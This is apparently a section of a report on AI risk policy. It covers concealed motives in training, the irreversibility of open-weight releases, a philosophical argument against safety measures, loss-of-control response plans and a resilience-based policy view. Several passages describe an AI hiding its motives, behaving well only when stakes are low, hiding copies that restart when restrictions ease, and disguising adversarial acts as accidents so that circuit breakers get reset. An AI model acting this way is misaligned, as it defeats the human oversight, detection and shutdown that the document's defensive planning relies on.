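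Christiano argues that training makes concealment less likely. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive work, so an AI that hid its abilities would score badly, and training would change it. This argument is much weaker for hidden motives. Christiano accepts that a very capable AI could perform well in training with almost any motive, because good performance preserves its influence.

Researchers could also look for bad motives inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. One commenter puts much of his remaining hope in tools for doing this, because they could reveal a problem before it was too late. Another replied that a company might find the problem and carry on anyway for fear that a competitor would overtake it. In that case, better detection would not lead to a rescue.

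### Publishing a model's weights

Some developers already release models by publishing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. This step is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o from every user. A developer that finds a fault in published weights can release a better version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer also has no logs of how people use the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer has a full record of the earlier state but meets neither of Waghmare and Sufi's other two conditions for an exact undo.

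An irreversible act is not always harmful. Publishing a model that can do little damage is as permanent as publishing a dangerous one, but it lets people run the model privately and lets researchers experiment on it without a company's permission, as Kaya and colleagues did in their database trials.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so the timing matters. Suppose 60% of a model's serious faults appear within six months of wide use. A developer that offers the model only on its own servers for those six months can still correct or withdraw it in response, and publishing later makes only the other 40% irreversible. The delay does not help with dangers that arise later, such as when someone combines an old model with better tools.

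### A philosophical argument against AI safety

All of this assumes that it is good to prevent failures or limit their damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) question that assumption in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher and make the fall worse, so it would be kinder to refuse.

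Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that people should not make AI safer. They exempt measures that do not increase danger later, such as sterilising surgical instruments. They want anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

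They consider five objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Safety will improve faster than the danger grows | It would have to become almost perfect, and it depends on fallible people and devices |
| A worse first failure will teach people more | If safety measures make one climb end worse, they do the same for every later climb |
| The benefits of AI will outweigh even a catastrophe | Nobody can predict the long-term effects well enough to gamble on this |
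| Catastrophe is certain, so safety can at least prevent smaller disasters on the way | It is not certain, and AI that seems safe attracts money that may bring it closer |
| People can limit the damage after a failure | Undoing harm takes much more precision than causing it, and nobody can bring back the dead |

Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, but they doubt that such measures could cope with a very powerful AI. Even if the AI's ability to repair damage grew as fast as its ability to cause damage, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough to cause irreversible damage.

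They also warn that rescue measures may spread out the timing of failures. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at one unit and doubles every year. A failure after five years would do 32 units of harm. If the failure were equally likely to come after three years or seven, the average time would be the same, but the expected harm would be 68 units.

The paper concedes that the climber might be better off with handles fixed to the rock. They would help her get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. The argument may therefore not apply to a measure that both prevents and limits failures.

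The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose again that damage doubles every year, and that a safety measure delays failure from the third year to the sixth. If failure is certain, the measure makes the damage eight times as large. But if it also lowers the chance of ever failing to below one in eight, it reduces the expected damage. Cappelen and colleagues think safety measures are unlikely to become that good, but they do not prove it.

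The argument also judges a measure only by the first failure that follows it. The paper discusses a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack will be on the town, which is larger, but people should still save the village. The paper accepts this and replies that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan. That is a fair reply to someone who is sure of catastrophe, but the same uncertainty counts against the paper's own first premise.

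A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the climber is a poor analogy for stopping work on more powerful AI, which is what Yudkowsky and others most want. Stopping would be like asking the climber to come down while she is still four feet up.

The argument is strongest against measures that developers treat as permission to take more risk. DORA found signs that software teams accept more instability when recovery is easy. A better rescue system would become such a measure if an AI company used it to justify deploying a more dangerous model. The company can avoid this by deciding how powerful a model to deploy before it counts on the rescue system to contain it.

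### Plans for losing control of an AI

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, starts from the point where prevention has failed. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a response plan for cases where control can be regained, but no response will work where it can't, so they have to act beforehand to make such a situation recoverable.

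He divides the recoverable cases into accidents and adversarial ones. In an accident, AI systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, or people might come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer switch it off. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control.

| Scale of the response | Accident | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AIs as a countermeasure |
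| Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| Widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher recommends preset circuit breakers for accidents, which act automatically and reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when measurements leave the safe range. Adversarial cases call for graduated measures, each authorised at a higher level than the last. Each measure would stay in place until people had verified that the threat was gone.

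Containing an adversarial AI would not be enough, because it might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that monitored the news and restarted them when restrictions eased. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, in which people remove the threat before they restore normal service.

The strongest measures against an AI could do as much harm as the AI. Cutting off power would interrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would use each level of response only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the response would cause. The same harm makes automatic shutdown risky at the highest level, because a false alarm could trigger it. If each year there were a one-in-1,000 chance of a real emergency and a one-in-100 chance of a false alarm, about ten of every eleven shutdowns would be mistakes.

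His most useful proposal is to invest in making failures that are "impossible" to reverse "extremely costly" to reverse instead. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot bypass it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can override through a network. Such measures lower u, the irreversible share of failures in the loss formula.

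He would also invest in making shutdowns survivable, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to expect one.

Yudkowsky would reply that all of these measures are repair channels, like Viking's radio, and can fail in the one case that matters. Gruetzemacher partly answers this by requiring circuit breakers that disconnect the system if anything interferes with them.

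The larger gap is detection, which he leaves out along with verification. His plan needs both because people have to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. If an adversarial AI made its actions look like an accident, operators might reset the circuit breaker and let it continue.

Gruetzemacher also outlines earlier plans from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. RAND's two plans concentrate on institutions. Somani and colleagues (2025) cover emergency readiness and coordination between organisations, and Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover the governance that has to be in place first. Gruetzemacher considers Apollo's plan, by Stix and colleagues (2025), the most thorough and specific of the three. It sorts incidents into types, and he adds a response for each type. The definitions of loss of control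 in the earlier plans are broader than his, so those plans are probably more useful for incidents as small as the 2026 break-ins.

Other RAND work covers the technical side. Vermeer examined ways to stop an AI that has already spread, including an internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a specialised AI that would hunt the first one. He found that a complete global shutdown of the internet would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher points out that the specialised AI might need to be as free of restrictions as its target, so it could become a second problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose security systems based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. The superintelligence would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people, which might fail or expose it.

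### Resilience as the main policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main goal of AI policy, for a much wider range of harms than loss of control. They argue that nobody can predict the risks of AI well enough to design policy around one of them, so they want governments to strengthen society's ability to notice harm, limit it and recover. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better cyber defence. Wildavsky made a similar case for resilience over anticipation.

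Narayanan and Kapoor also object to policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. Such limits are hard to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, and they create single points of failure because everyone depends on the same few models. They would rather put many defences close to where the harm occurs. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, but a model asked to write a polite email often cannot tell that the email is part of a fraud.

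The case made in "AI as Normal Technology" rests on the assumption that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Even if laboratories make rapid progress, the paper predicts that hospitals, banks and governments will adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there do serious damage. An AI would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would find its faults while they were still easy to fix.

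Yudkowsky's example of the ten dollars and the billion is an objection to this point. Good behaviour in minor tasks is strong evidence about an AI that makes honest mistakes but weak evidence about one that can tell when the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a problem for engineers to study, and think predictions that it will lead to catastrophe are too speculative to justify drastic policies.

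The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against another part of the assumption. Nobody had decided to trust those models with access to other companies' systems, so slow and careful adoption by institutions would not have protected the victims. But society as a whole could recover from the break-ins, and they led to better monitoring and isolation, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn to manage AI.

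The disagreement matters most for open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor say open releases build resilience because they increase competition and let defenders use the same tools as attackers. They acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control if their view of AI is wrong, and by then nobody could take the weights back.
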